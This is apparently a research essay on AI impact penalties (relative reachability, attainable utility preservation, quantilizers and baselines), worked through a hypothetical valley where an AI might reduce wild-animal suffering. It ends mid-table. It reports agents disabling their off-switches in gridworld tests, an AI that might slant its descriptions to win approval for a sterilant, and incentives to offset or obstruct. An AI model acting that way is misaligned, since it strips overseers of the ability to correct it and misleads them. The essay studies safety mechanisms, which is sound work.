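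Shah and colleagues also tested whether a penalty keeps a robot from helping. A toy train stopped unless the robot gave it a new battery every ten steps, and nobody restocked the batteries. Both penalties counted using a battery as a side effect. When the task reward included keeping the train running, agents with either penalty kept it running only if the penalty weight was small. When the reward was only for reaching a door, agents let the train stop with or without a penalty. The inference algorithm kept the train running in both versions, because a running train and a missing battery suggested that the owner had been using batteries to run it.

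An AI built to vaccinate foxes is like the agent whose reward included the train. The penalty discourages it from doing its task, but a designer can compensate by lowering the penalty's weight. If an AI built to count birds comes across a starving fawn, no choice of weight will make it help, because its reward does not include the fawn's welfare, just as the reward of the agent that only had to reach the door did not include the train.

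Lindner and colleagues call unplanned benefits *positive side effects*. They imagine an AI that discovers a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air while doing another job. It ought to use the discovery, but an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so. In another example, a chemical plant's AI is penalized for every kilogram of waste, so it may choose a process that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the penalty's weight doesn't solve the problem, because a high weight shuts the plant down and a low one risks releasing the poison. The penalty has to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and Lindner and colleagues consider how to specify that an open question.

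### Four acts in one valley

How much the objection matters depends on the kind of help. Consider four things an AI might do in the valley:

- It scatters baits that vaccinate the foxes against rabies.
- It gives the deer a contraceptive that wears off after two years, so that fewer fawns starve.
- It eradicates a parasitic fly whose larvae eat living deer.
- It sterilizes the whole region.

The table applies the earlier illustrations to these acts. The fly is one of the valley's ten species. Of AUP's thirty auxiliary goals, three require living animals and none depends on the fly. For the quantilizer, suppose 8% of managers' plans involve vaccination, one in 10,000 contraception, one in 100,000 eradicating a parasite and one in a million sterilization.

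| Act | Relative reachability | AUP, using existing equipment | AUP, building a new network | Highest chance per decision, 0.01-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine baits | 0 | About 0 | 0.20 | No limit |
| Reversible contraception | 0 | About 0 | 0.20 | 1% |
| Eradicate one parasite | 0.5 | About 0 | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| Sterilize the region | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.01% |

These penalties are for carrying out each act. They don't include the effect of the incentive some baselines give an AI to undo its help afterwards.

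Relative reachability penalizes none of the helpful acts more than elimination. Vaccination and contraception incur no penalty, because every species survives and the deer can recover. If the designer discounts reachability over time, contraception incurs a small penalty because the deer take time to recover. With γ_r at 0.99 a month, a two-year wait lowers the reachability of the old deer population from 1 to about 0.79.

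The penalty also discourages eradicating the parasite, a fly that eats deer alive, because one extinction incurs half the maximum penalty, whatever the species. In the earlier example, sterilization scored 9,000 units better than vaccination, so the penalty weight has to be slightly above 9,000 to prevent it. At that weight, eradicating the fly incurs a penalty of about 4,500 units. The AI would do it only if the fly caused nearly half of all the suffering left in the valley.

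AUP can penalize all three kinds of help more than elimination (0.20 against 0.10) if only the help requires a new network. If both or neither require it, elimination gets the larger penalty.

Quantilization limits an act according to how rarely people do it. Among the four acts in the table, sterilization has the strictest limit. But people have never given genetic painkillers to newborn wild animals, so a base distribution that contained only past decisions would give Johannsen's proposal a probability of zero, and the quantilizer would be more likely to sterilize a region than to try them. Habitat clearance makes up 2% of managers' plans, and the cap does not limit it, although it limits contraception to a probability of 1% and eradicating the fly to 0.1%.

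### Penalizing losses or any change

One way to let the AI help is to penalize it only when it reduces its options or abilities. Relative reachability normally does this, while AUP penalizes any change in them, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that either measure can use either rule.

Under a losses-only version of AUP, building the vaccination network has no penalty, because the network only adds to what the AI can do. Sterilizing the region has a penalty of 0.10 whether or not the AI builds a network first. All three kinds of help now rank above elimination.

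Penalizing any change can mean penalizing the restoration of a species as heavily as its elimination. Suppose the valley's frogs have died out, and a zoo offers the AI a breeding group that will otherwise go elsewhere. If the AI accepts, it can reach all 1,024 combinations of species instead of 512. A version of relative reachability that penalized gains as well as losses would give accepting the frogs a penalty of 0.5, the same as for wiping them out.

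AUP still penalizes gains in ability because, according to Turner and colleagues, an AI that avoids being switched off ends up more able than if it had done nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase.

Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld called Survival, where an agent could disable an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode before the agent reached its goal.

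| Penalty | Compared with the starting state | Compared with having done nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, losses only | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
| Relative reachability, any change | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Leaves the switch alone | Disables the switch |
| Attainable utility, any change | Leaves the switch alone | Leaves the switch alone |

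Krakovna and colleagues think the agents in the middle column left the switch alone because disabling it is irreversible. That protection may not be dependable. In Turner and colleagues' experiments with the same puzzle, both a version of AUP that used the starting state and a losses-only version disabled the switch. The pattern in the right-hand column also depends on what shutdown involves. It didn't appear in a different test, where an interrupted agent got stuck instead of having its episode end.

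Counting gains works only if the agent also looks far enough ahead. The version of AUP that learned by trial and error counted gains but compared its options only one step ahead, before the shutdown happened. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch changes that goal's value by only 1 if the agent compares the two options one step ahead, but by 250 if it compares disabling the switch with being shut down.

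The same choice arises in the valley if the managers discover the AI's plan to sterilize it and are about to turn the AI off. Each of the AI's thirty goals is worth 1 if the AI does nothing and 10 if it disables the switch. The scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 9 if AUP counts any change and 0 if it counts only losses. The losses-only rule also removes the penalty for seizing a country's airfields, which was 1.0 in the earlier example. A designer who adopted that rule to let an AI vaccinate foxes would remove the part of AUP most likely to prevent a global elimination campaign.

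Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge the opposite problem, that penalizing any change can do more than penalizing only losses to stop an agent from making improvements. A designer could try to avoid both problems by applying the losses-only rule to wildlife and protecting the off-switch separately. Nayebi's ranked objectives already protect the off-switch. The designer would still need some other restraint on gaining power, because an AI can take control of a great deal without touching its off-switch.

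A penalty that counts only losses can still prevent some rescues. Tong and colleagues meant their penalty to count only negative effects, but on its own it almost always kept their agent from freeing the person in the vat, because smashing the vat counted as a loss. Relative reachability also ignores gains, but it assigns a penalty of 0.5 to the extinction of the parasitic fly because that extinction is a loss.

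The rule may also permit changes that interventionists oppose. Horta suggests that they and environmentalists could both oppose turning deserts green. Irrigation brings in plants and then enormous numbers of small animals. If every desert species survived somewhere nearby, a losses-only penalty might not apply to the project at all.

### Waiting until people know more

Defenders of impact penalties can reply that an AI can leave the fly alone now and still eradicate it later. Careful interventionists accept much of this reasoning. Wild Animal Initiative's *Long-term design considerations for wild animal welfare interventions* (2019) recommends putting off long-lasting, hard-to-reverse interventions until people are highly confident that they will help. The group's *Ensuring positive outcomes when managing wildlife for welfare* is more permissive about help that people can easily reverse and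 closely monitor. It allows "safe mistakes", which means trying something likely to benefit many animals before anyone knows whether it benefits animals on average.

Relative reachability nearly matches this advice. It allows the baits and the contraceptive, discourages eradicating the fly, and discourages sterilization most. The objection that it preserves harm is therefore weaker against relative reachability than against AUP, at least for help that leaves every species in place.

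How long the AI should wait depends on what people already know. Suppose eradicating the fly would probably prevent 10 units of suffering a year, but might instead add 20 because more deer would survive to starve in winter. Suppose also that research would eventually settle the question, and that we count suffering over the next 100 years without discounting.

| Chance that eradication helps | Expected saving if the AI acts now | Longest wait for an answer that is still worthwhile |
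|---|---|---|
| 70% | 100 units | About 86 years |
| 95% | 850 units | About 10 years |

At 70%, acting now saves only 1 unit a year on average. Waiting ten years and then acting only if the answer is favourable would save 630 units in all, so waiting is clearly better. At 95%, acting now is better if the research would take longer than about a decade.

Relative reachability can't make this distinction. Its penalty for eradicating the fly is 0.5 whether the chance of success is 70%, 95% or 100%, because the penalty measures which states the AI can reach, not how well anyone understands them. Better knowledge could raise the expected reward for acting, but it wouldn't lower the penalty. A designer who wanted the AI to eventually stop waiting would have to lower the penalty's weight or change the list of states by hand.

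Writers also disagree about whether we will ever have the necessary knowledge. *The Problem of Wild Animal Suffering* argues that we have no reason to trust large interventions because ecosystems are indeterministic, and expects this to remain true for the foreseeable future. If so, the advice to wait becomes advice never to make large interventions. Practical Ethics replies that limited knowledge, now or later, is no argument against interventions that are cautious and well informed. This reply is convincing for vaccine baits, which people have tested for decades, but less so for eradicating the fly, where the dispute is about whether anyone could be well informed enough.

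Supporters of research face a version of the same problem. *Wild Animal Initiative: When does research become impact?*, a forum post, argues that donors shouldn't fund research indefinitely without clearer checkpoints for when wild animals stand to benefit. *Why hasn't WAI implemented interventions yet?* explains that persuading policymakers to act at scale takes an established scientific field. One sign it lists of such a field is having at least two of a regular conference, a dedicated journal and a professional society. These are reasonable goals for an organization, but a field could meet them all before anyone had studied the fly.

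During the delay, the larvae keep eating deer. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on gene drives, asks whether people who gained the power to prevent such suffering and chose not to use it would be morally responsible for it. An AI could shorten the delay by doing some of the research itself. Field trials and computer models have little impact, so none of the penalties need to prevent this research. Delay is much easier to defend if the AI uses the time to find out whether the intervention would work.

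### Exceptions that people approve

Another reply is that people can approve specific kinds of help in advance. Lindner and colleagues describe earlier research in which an AI asks an overseer which features of its surroundings it may change. In the valley, the managers could remove the fly from the species counted in the relative reachability penalty. The penalty for eradicating the fly would then fall from 0.5 to 0, while the penalty for losing the frogs would stay at 0.5. For a quantilizer, the managers could add the plan to the base distribution with 1% probability, and a 0.01-quantilizer could then choose it every time it ranked first.

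Any exception has to be worded narrowly. A suffering-minimizing AI with permission to eradicate "parasites" could remove many species, because a large share of all animals are parasites. Exceptions are also hard to write for AUP. If the managers exempt the vaccination network from the penalty, the AI gains depots and drones that it could also use to spread a sterilant.

People may take a long time to agree on an exception. Johannsen hopes to use methods that include engineered gene drives, which spread a genetic change rapidly through a wild population. *Novel organisms and the ethics of conservation* (2024) describes gene drives as a particularly contested tool in conservation. Johannsen advises advocates to hold off on gene editing for now and build support for familiar measures, such as vaccination and parasite reduction.

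The animals that benefit first will probably be those whose diseases trouble people. Horta observes that governments and park managers have vaccinated or fed wild animals mainly to protect human health or preserve tourist attractions. Rabies would therefore get an exception quickly, while a beetle disease might never get one, even if it caused far more suffering, because no voter or farmer would ask for it.

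### Asking instead of refusing

Lindner and colleagues suggest that an AI could ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high, particularly if it conflicts with the task reward. The delay would then last only as long as someone takes to answer, instead of years. That person could also consider what the formula leaves out, such as the difference between a frog and a parasitic fly.

Requiring the AI to ask works only if the right acts trigger a question. Suppose it has to ask whenever the unweighted penalty is above 0.15. Under relative reachability, it would ask about eradicating the fly and sterilizing the region, but use the baits and the contraceptive without asking. That is close to what a careful manager would want. Under AUP, it would ask before building a vaccination network (0.20), but could sterilize the region with its existing equipment (0.10) without asking. Lowering the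 threshold to 0.05 would make it ask about sterilization too, but also about almost every useful piece of new equipment.

A quantilizer could ask a person for approval before carrying out any plan that people rarely choose. It would then ask about both the frog vaccine and the sterilant, and the person could tell them apart even though its cap treats both the same. It wouldn't ask about clearing habitat, since people do that often.

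Developers also have to make sure that the AI actually asks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained agents partly on examples of mistakes, and none learned to ask which contact the user meant when a task left this unclear. The paper concludes that agents need positive examples of asking. It is safer to build the pause into the system that runs the agent. Overman and Bayati allow for this, since the cautious option that a heavily penalized agent falls back on can be to defer.

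The valley's managers might take a week to answer a question, a short delay compared with a decade of research. But they may not know whether eradicating the fly would help, and would then have to choose between guessing and waiting. They would also depend on the AI for much of their information. An AI that scored outcomes only by suffering would have a reason to describe the sterilant in whatever way would make them most likely to approve it.

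## Whether any penalty weight outweighs the reward for elimination

In the valley example, sterilization scores 9,000 units better than vaccination, so a designer who uses relative reachability can prevent it with a penalty weight slightly above 9,000. Suppose the AI later takes charge of a thousand such valleys. Sterilizing all of them scores 9 million units better than vaccinating, but the unweighted penalty for losing every species is still at most 1, so the designer needs a weight a thousand times as large. With that weight, an AI in charge of a single valley would never eradicate the parasitic fly, because the penalty would be 4.5 million units and the valley contains only 10,000 units of suffering.

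### A bounded reward and an unbounded penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) anticipated this problem in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, before anyone had proposed relative reachability or AUP. Their AI maximizes u − λR, where u is the task reward and R is the impact penalty. They require u to have a maximum that the AI can nearly reach without much difficulty, and they put no maximum on R. A spam-filtering AI can then earn nearly the maximum reward by filtering spam, while shutting down the internet would add very little reward and a large penalty.

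A suffering-minimizing AI's reward can grow with every animal it counts, but relative reachability can't exceed 1, and neither can AUP's scaled penalty for the losses from any one action. AUP's penalty can be higher if the action also makes the AI more capable, but an AI that already had the means could kill every animal on Earth in one action and incur a penalty of at most λ, the penalty weight.

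The right weight also depends on the units of the reward. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying the task reward and the weight λ by the same number leaves the AI's best policy unchanged. If the reward counts suffering per insect rather than per thousand insects, λ must therefore be a thousand times as large to have the same effect.

Armstrong and Levinstein's first measure of impact, R, doesn't meet their requirement. They describe the world using millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values has one probability if the AI is switched on and another if it stays off. R is the largest difference between these two probabilities for any combination, so it is at most 1.

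R can also be tiny after a disaster. Suppose that with the AI off, a million combinations are equally likely, and the frogs are alive in all of them. With the AI on, a different million are equally likely, and the frogs are dead in all of them. No combination's probability changes by more than one in a million, so R is one in a million. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions might work. Adding up all the differences in probability would fix this example, but the sum could never exceed 2.

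Another of their measures comes closer. It finds the goal, from a large set, whose expected score the AI's existence changes most. If someone had included a goal that counts living wild animals, the penalty would grow with every animal removed, just as the reward does, so a single weight could protect both a valley and a continent.

### All the species or none

The species model shows how the AI would respond to a given weight. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1 − 2^(−k) for *k* extinctions. If removing each species reduces suffering by *g*, the net value of removing *k* species is

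gk − λ(1 − 2^(−k))

Each extinction adds the same reward as the one before but only half the penalty. The net value is therefore convex in *k* and highest at one end of the range, so the AI removes either all *n* species or none. It removes them all if λ is below gn/(1 − 2^(−n)), which is about 10.01 when *n* is 10 and *g* is 1.

| Species removed | Net value, λ = 1.5 | Net value, λ = 8 | Net value, λ = 12 |
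|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −3.00 | −5.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | −4.00 | −7.50 |
| 5 | 3.55 | −2.75 | −6.63 |
| 8 | 6.51 | 0.03 | −3.95 |
| 10 | 8.50 | 2.01 | −1.99 |

With λ at 8, the AI's total reward exceeds its total penalty only at the eighth extinction. An AI that considered one extinction at a time would never start, because the first adds 1 unit of reward and 4 of penalty. Any weight above 2 would deter that AI, but deterring one that plans all ten extinctions together takes a weight above 10. A designer could test a weight of 8 on the first kind of AI, see it leave the valley alone, and then lose the valley's ecosystem after upgrading the AI to plan further ahead.

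If the AI gains equally from eliminating each species, no penalty weight will make it eradicate one harmful species and then stop. After each extinction, the remaining penalty shrinks faster than the remaining reward, so a larger weight is needed to protect the surviving species.

| Species already lost | Weight needed to protect the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 32 |
| 5 | 165 |
| 9 | 1,024 |

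These figures apply even if the AI didn't cause the earlier extinctions, as long as its list of states still includes the lost species. With λ at 12, the AI leaves an intact valley alone, but if a disease then wipes out the frogs, the AI removes the other nine species. The designer could restore the protection by taking frogs off the list before the AI acts.

Other penalties lead to different behaviour. If the list has one entry per species, each extinction adds a penalty of λ/10, and the AI removes only the species whose removal gains more than that. AUP with random goals penalizes early extinctions lightly and late ones heavily. In the same valley, an AI with that penalty removes eight species when λ is 10, four when λ is 100, and only one when λ is between about 515 and 1,027. When the gains are equal, however, the AI has no reason to choose the fly over the frogs.

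### When one species causes most of the harm

The gains may not be equal, since a real parasite might cause far more suffering than its neighbours. Suppose eradicating the fly saves G units of suffering and removing each of the other nine species saves 1. Under relative reachability, eradicating the fly is worthwhile only if the penalty weight λ is below 2G. Once the fly is gone, λ has to be above 18 to protect the other species. Both conditions can hold only if G is above about 9, so the fly has to cause more suffering than the other nine species combined.

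| Suffering saved by eradicating the fly | Weights at which the AI eradicates only the fly |
|---|---|
| 5 | None |
| 12 | 18 to 24 |
| 30 | 18 to 60 |
| 100 | 18 to 200 |

The condition is stricter for two parasites. The AI would eradicate both and spare the other eight species only if each parasite caused about one and a half times as much suffering as those eight combined.

This favors a campaign like the one against the screwworm, if a single fly species causes most of the suffering in a place. But Tomasik attributes most suffering to the short lives of small animals in general, which would spread it over many species. If one species did account for most of it, that species might be a harmless beetle whose larvae starve by the billions, and the AI would eradicate it at the same weights.

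### A single charge against a yearly benefit

So far, the AI has been rewarded once and penalized once for each extinction. Krakovna and colleagues recommend a baseline that penalizes each change only once, "at the same time as it is rewarded". This suits their conveyor-belt test, in which the agent earns a single reward of 50 points for taking a vase off the belt. But a suffering-minimizing AI is rewarded every year that the valley stays empty.

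With a discount factor of γ, a benefit of 1 unit a year forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) units in total. A one-time penalty has to outweigh that total.

| Yearly discount factor | Total value of 1 unit a year | Weight needed to protect ten species |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1,001 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,010 |

A designer who calculated the weight from a single year's suffering would therefore set it about 100 times too low at γ = 0.99, and the error would be larger for a more patient AI (one with a higher γ). The weight of 9,000 in the vaccination example avoids this error because it was calculated from totals that cover all future years.

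If the penalty instead applied every year that the species stayed lost, the benefit and the penalty would grow by the same factor, so a weight just above 10 would again be enough. Some baselines do penalize the AI repeatedly, but they would also penalize it every year for a successful rescue, which is why Turner and colleagues preferred a single penalty.

### Finding the weight by trial

Nobody can calculate these thresholds for a real forest, so a designer would probably look for the weight λ by trial and error. One method is to start with λ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might make a million small reductions without any effect, then skip the useful range with the next one. Lindner and colleagues add that if the designer always lowers λ by the same amount, every setting tried may produce either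 inaction or unsafe behaviour.

In the valley example, if eradicating the fly saves 12 units, the useful range for λ is 18 to 24. A designer who starts at 1,000 and keeps halving λ sees no activity at 31, and at about 16 the AI sterilizes the valley. A designer who lowers λ by 10% each time would reach 22.5, where the AI eradicates the fly and stops. But if eradicating the fly saves only 5 units, there is no useful range. Even the designer who lowers λ by 10% each time sees no activity until λ falls below 14, and then the AI sterilizes the valley.

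*How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (TurnTrout, 2020), a post under Turner's username, works out when gradually lowering λ is safe. It scores every plan between 0 and 1. Suppose every catastrophe has at least *r* times the impact of any reasonable plan worth considering, and the reasonable plans' scores span a range of *s*. If *r* times *s* is greater than 1, the AI will adopt a reasonable plan first, and the designer can then lower λ by a factor of at least *r* times *s* before the AI adopts a catastrophic one. For example, if *r* is 10 and *s* is 0.3, that factor is 3.

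Relative reachability does poorly by this test because its penalty for losing all ten species is only about twice its penalty for losing one. With *r* at 2, *s* must be above one half, which means that eradicating the fly must provide more than half of the total benefit, as in the earlier result. With one entry per species, *r* is 10, and eradicating the fly needs to provide only a little more than a tenth of the total benefit.

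The margin is relative, so the designer also needs a safe initial allowance for impact. TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making one paperclip and increasing the allowance by that amount each time. For a wildlife AI, the first allowance might be the impact of dropping one vaccine bait.

Experiments offer some support for this approach. A LessWrong post, *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation*, reports that raising the permitted impact step by step worked for finding a safe level. Turner and colleagues likewise observe that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent becomes effective. However, their gridworlds reset after each episode, and a designer cannot try again after a species goes extinct.

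A designer could run the trials in a simulated valley instead. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing an AI in a series of environments that increasingly resemble the real one. The designer could then find the jump from inaction to sterilization without harming real animals. But the weight at which the jump happens depends on how many beetles there are and how much each one suffers. If the simulation contains half the true amount of suffering, the designer will choose a weight about half as large as the valley needs.

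There may also be no weight that lets the AI do anything useful safely. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that people might report and discuss anything the AI did, which could affect economic policy and the future of AI. If all of that counts as impact, even a small success brings a large penalty. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in chaotic systems, where any ordinary action eventually changes almost everything. In the valley, one bait could change which foxes meet and so which cubs are born. Relative reachability avoids this problem if its states list only which species are present, because every species survives the bait.

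### Exempting the benefit

Armstrong and Levinstein think designers can describe the benefit they want much better than all the harms they fear. They therefore suggest keeping the penalty strong and making an exception for the benefit. In their example, an AI recommends one of a thousand stocks. If the AI is off, a random process picks one. Afterwards, someone announces whether the chosen stock did better than all the others. The designer measures impact by comparing only worlds in which the announcement was favourable. A random pick would have produced the same announcement one time in a thousand, so the AI isn't penalized for the success itself, only for anything else it changes.

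This could work well for wildlife medicine. An AI could choose among a thousand candidate vaccines for the chytrid fungus, with a random choice as the alternative. Choosing the best vaccine would carry no more penalty than picking it at random. The sterilant wouldn't be among the candidates, and λ could stay high enough to discourage the AI from doing anything else.

The method depends on people drawing up a safe list. Armstrong and Levinstein also consider exempting whatever message the AI sends, but warn that the message itself could be very dangerous. An AI free to write any treatment plan could recommend the sterilant.

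### Capping the reward

The most direct fix is to give the AI a bounded objective. Suppose its score is the share of the valley's suffering that it prevents. Sterilization scores 0.95 and vaccination 0.05. Under relative reachability with λ at 1, sterilization has a net value of about −0.05 and vaccination still has 0.05, so the AI vaccinates. The same weight works for a thousand valleys because the score still can't exceed 1.

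In a comment on the 2020 post, Donald Hobson worried about a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which no ordinary penalty weight would stop. Turner replied that utility in the post can't exceed 1. He is correct, but the bound has to apply to the whole plan's total utility. If the AI can score up to 1 every year, its total can reach 100 with a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

A bound helps less with AUP. In the thirty-goal example, sterilizing with existing equipment has a higher score and a lower penalty (0.10) than building a vaccination network (0.20). TurnTrout calls the worse plan in such a pair *dominated* and proves that the AI won't choose it at any weight. As λ rises past 9.5, the AI switches directly from sterilizing the valley to doing nothing.

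The repair is harder to justify if the designer really wants as little wild-animal suffering as possible. Armstrong and Levinstein want the AI to be able to get close to the maximum fairly easily. That is reasonable for filtering spam, but an AI can get close to zero wild-animal suffering only by eliminating nearly all wild animals. The designer could instead give the maximum reward for a 5% reduction, and the AI would vaccinate the foxes and then stop. Someone who accepts Tomasik's argument would consider that goal badly wrong, because it gives no weight to the other 95% of the suffering.

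### A limit that no reward can buy out

A designer could also forbid any plan whose impact exceeds a fixed limit. In the species model, a limit of 0.6 permits one extinction (0.5) and rules out two (0.75), however much suffering the second would prevent. The AI then eradicates only one species, a result that no penalty weight could produce if each eradication brought the same gain. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight corresponds to some set of limits, but TurnTrout shows that some plans that are best under a limit are never best under a weight.

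Krakovna and colleagues consider limits on impact too inflexible for general use, since they could stop an agent from breaking eggs to make an omelette. That inflexibility is an advantage when the task itself is to eliminate an ecosystem, because a limit still applies even if the designer states the goal exactly as intended and the reward is unbounded.

If the limit applies to *expected* impact, the AI could still take a 60% chance of sterilizing the valley. That has an expected penalty of just under 0.6 and an expected gain of 6 units, compared with 1 unit for a single extinction. If the limit applies to the worst possible outcome, the AI may be unable to do anything, because almost any field project has some tiny chance of a serious accident. The designer would have to decide what chance of a disaster is acceptable.

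The limit also has to cover everything the AI ever does, because ten extinctions in succession add 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, each below 0.6. Even a lifetime limit might not be enough if people use many AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. In the valley, ten AIs that may each remove one species could eliminate all ten. Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but describe this as a patch for one problem.

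For AUP, no limit gives the right result in the thirty-goal example, because any limit that allows the vaccination network also allows sterilization with existing equipment.

### Insurance against a wrong goal

Supporters of impact penalties can reply that a penalty isn't meant to override a goal the designer really holds. If λ reflects the designer's suspicion that the reward is wrong, as Turner and colleagues suggest, the penalty is insurance against that mistake, and its value depends on how likely the mistake is and how bad it would be.

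Suppose the designer thinks there is a 10% chance that the objective is wrong and that, if it is, sterilizing the valley would be a terrible loss. If the objective is right, sterilization gains 9,000 units over vaccination. Vaccination is then the better choice if the possible loss is more than 81,000 units, or nine times the gain. If the designer puts the chance of a mistake at only 1%, the loss has to be more than 891,000 units, and a designer with no doubts would set λ to zero.

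This insurance makes sense for someone who finds Tomasik's argument plausible but might be mistaken about what insects feel. It also suits early AIs that have a narrow job and aren't supposed to reshape the world. *Four ways an impact measure could help alignment*, another LessWrong post, lists restricting such AIs as one use of an impact measure. That description covers an AI that vaccinates foxes but not one that decides how many animals should exist.

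A designer may not need an impact penalty as insurance against elimination in particular. Marklund and colleagues point out that a designer can usually patch an objective to rule out any one failure once someone has identified it. But nobody can list every failure in advance. A designer who has thought about sterilized valleys and doesn't want them can forbid them directly, and one who wants them has no reason to choose a high λ. The weight matters most when the designer has never considered elimination, but such a designer also wouldn't know how large a reward the penalty had to outweigh.

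## How the baseline decides what counts as ecological impact

The calculations so far have assumed that the valley would stay intact if the AI left it alone. But real ecosystems change by themselves. Meadows grow into woodland, fires burn, and species sometimes die out. A designer therefore has to decide whether the baseline should change too.

### Three baselines

Suppose an AI has managed the valley for ten years. Krakovna and colleagues describe three states with which a designer could compare the valley today:

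- The *starting-state baseline*, s_0, is the valley on the day the AI began work.
- The *inaction baseline*, s_t^(0), is the valley as it would be today if the AI had done nothing for the whole ten years.
- The *stepwise inaction baseline*, s_t^(t−1), is the valley as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action.

The number in brackets is the step at which the imaginary AI stops acting. AUP's original penalty compares each action with the noop, so it uses the stepwise baseline.

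On its own, the stepwise baseline misses delayed damage. If an AI drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later. By the step when it hits the ground, it would break even if the AI did nothing, so the AI is never penalized. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, a forecast of what would happen if the AI did nothing from a given state onward. The AI makes one forecast from the state after its action and another from the state after doing nothing for that step. The vase breaks only in the first forecast, so the AI is penalized when it lets go.

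Turner and colleagues compare the two forecasts at a single future step, which misses anything that happens later. Krakovna and colleagues average over the whole forecast:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V(s_k)

Here s_k is the state *k* steps into the forecast, and V(s_k) measures how well the AI could reach some state, or pursue some auxiliary goal, from there. The weights add up to 1 and are smaller for later steps. The penalty depends on the difference between the two averages.

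A rollout of this kind assumes that the AI takes one action and then does nothing. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent that jumps but, in the forecast, can't plan its landing. Wildlife rescues often depend on later actions too. In 1987, biologists caught the last wild California condor so that the species could breed in captivity, and they have since released condors back into the wild. A forecast in which the biologists stopped work after the capture would show the birds starving in their cages. An AI that took the valley's last frogs into captivity could likewise be penalized for their extinction. Lindner and colleagues suggest basing the forecast on the AI's current policy instead.

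### Sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues built two gridworlds to show what can go wrong. In *Sushi*, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt, so it should leave the sushi alone. But a penalty that compares the world with the starting state gives the agent a reason to take the dish away, because the sushi can't be brought back once the person has eaten it. The researchers call this *interference*.

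In *Vase*, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline counts an intact vase as a deviation. The agent may be penalized for that deviation at every step until it puts the vase back on the belt. Putting the vase back after collecting the points is called *offsetting*, and it undoes the task.

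The Sushi failures occurred only with the starting-state baseline, and the Vase failures only with the inaction baseline.

| Penalty | Sushi, starting-state baseline | Vase, inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Leaves the sushi | Puts the vase back |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Leaves the sushi | Keeps the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |
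| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | Takes the sushi | Keeps the vase safe |
| Relative reachability, any change | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |
| Attainable utility, losses only | Takes the sushi | Mixed results |
| Attainable utility, any change | Takes the sushi | Puts the vase back |

The unreachability agent left the sushi alone because, as in the box puzzle, it received the maximum penalty whatever it did. The undiscounted, losses-only version of relative reachability did not penalize lifting the vase off the belt, because that action is reversible. The agent therefore had no penalty to offset, and the vase stayed safe.

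With the stepwise baseline, every penalty passed both tests. Agents with no penalty nearly passed too, scoring 0.8 on Sushi and 0.98 on Vase, where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The wrong baseline therefore created problems that agents without a penalty didn't have. All the agents had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, which nobody has for a forest.

Krakovna and colleagues repeated the Sushi test in 2020 with their reward for future tasks. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode without a baseline and in none with an inaction baseline. With an approximate version of the reward, the inaction baseline cut interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05.

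### Keeping the forest as the AI found it

An AI with a starting-state baseline would treat the forest much as the agent treated the sushi. Suppose a meadow in the valley is turning into woodland, a process ecologists call succession. The AI is penalized for any meadow species that disappears, so it has a reason to cut down saplings. It also has a reason to put out every fire, although some pines need fire to open their cones. The US Forest Service tried this from 1935, aiming to put out each fire by ten o'clock on the morning after it was reported. Dead wood and undergrowth built up in many forests, and later fires burned hotter.

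The 2020 paper gives a formal test for interference. Take away the agent's task and leave only the reward for keeping options open. If the agent can now score higher by acting than by following the default, it has an *interference incentive*. The paper works through a world with two states, which could stand for a meadow and a woodland. If the agent does nothing, the meadow becomes woodland and can't change back. Without a baseline, the agent has an incentive to preserve the meadow whenever

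F(meadow) > (1 − γ) · F(woodland)

where F is the probability that a future task requires that state. At γ = 0.99, the agent preserves the meadow unless people are at least 100 times as likely to want woodland. The meadow is worth more to the agent because it can still become woodland later. The same reasoning applies to natural extinction, since a valley with frogs can lose them but a valley without frogs can't regain them.

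An AI that refused to let frogs die out, which conservationists might welcome, would also protect the parasitic fly for the same reason. In the species model, the AI is penalized 0.5 for each year without the fly, whether the fly died out naturally or the valley's managers eradicated it. The AI would therefore have a reason to obstruct the managers' campaign even if it had no part in it.

### Curing the foxes and then culling them

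With an inaction baseline, the AI has no reason to prevent succession or stop the managers, because those changes would have happened without it. But it may have a reason to reverse its own successes. Suppose, using invented figures and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that the managers give an AI 100 points for ridding the foxes of rabies. More foxes survive than would have otherwise, and the AI loses 10 points a year for the difference. It could remove the difference with a cull that would deduct 5 points.

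| Plan | Reward | Penalties and costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
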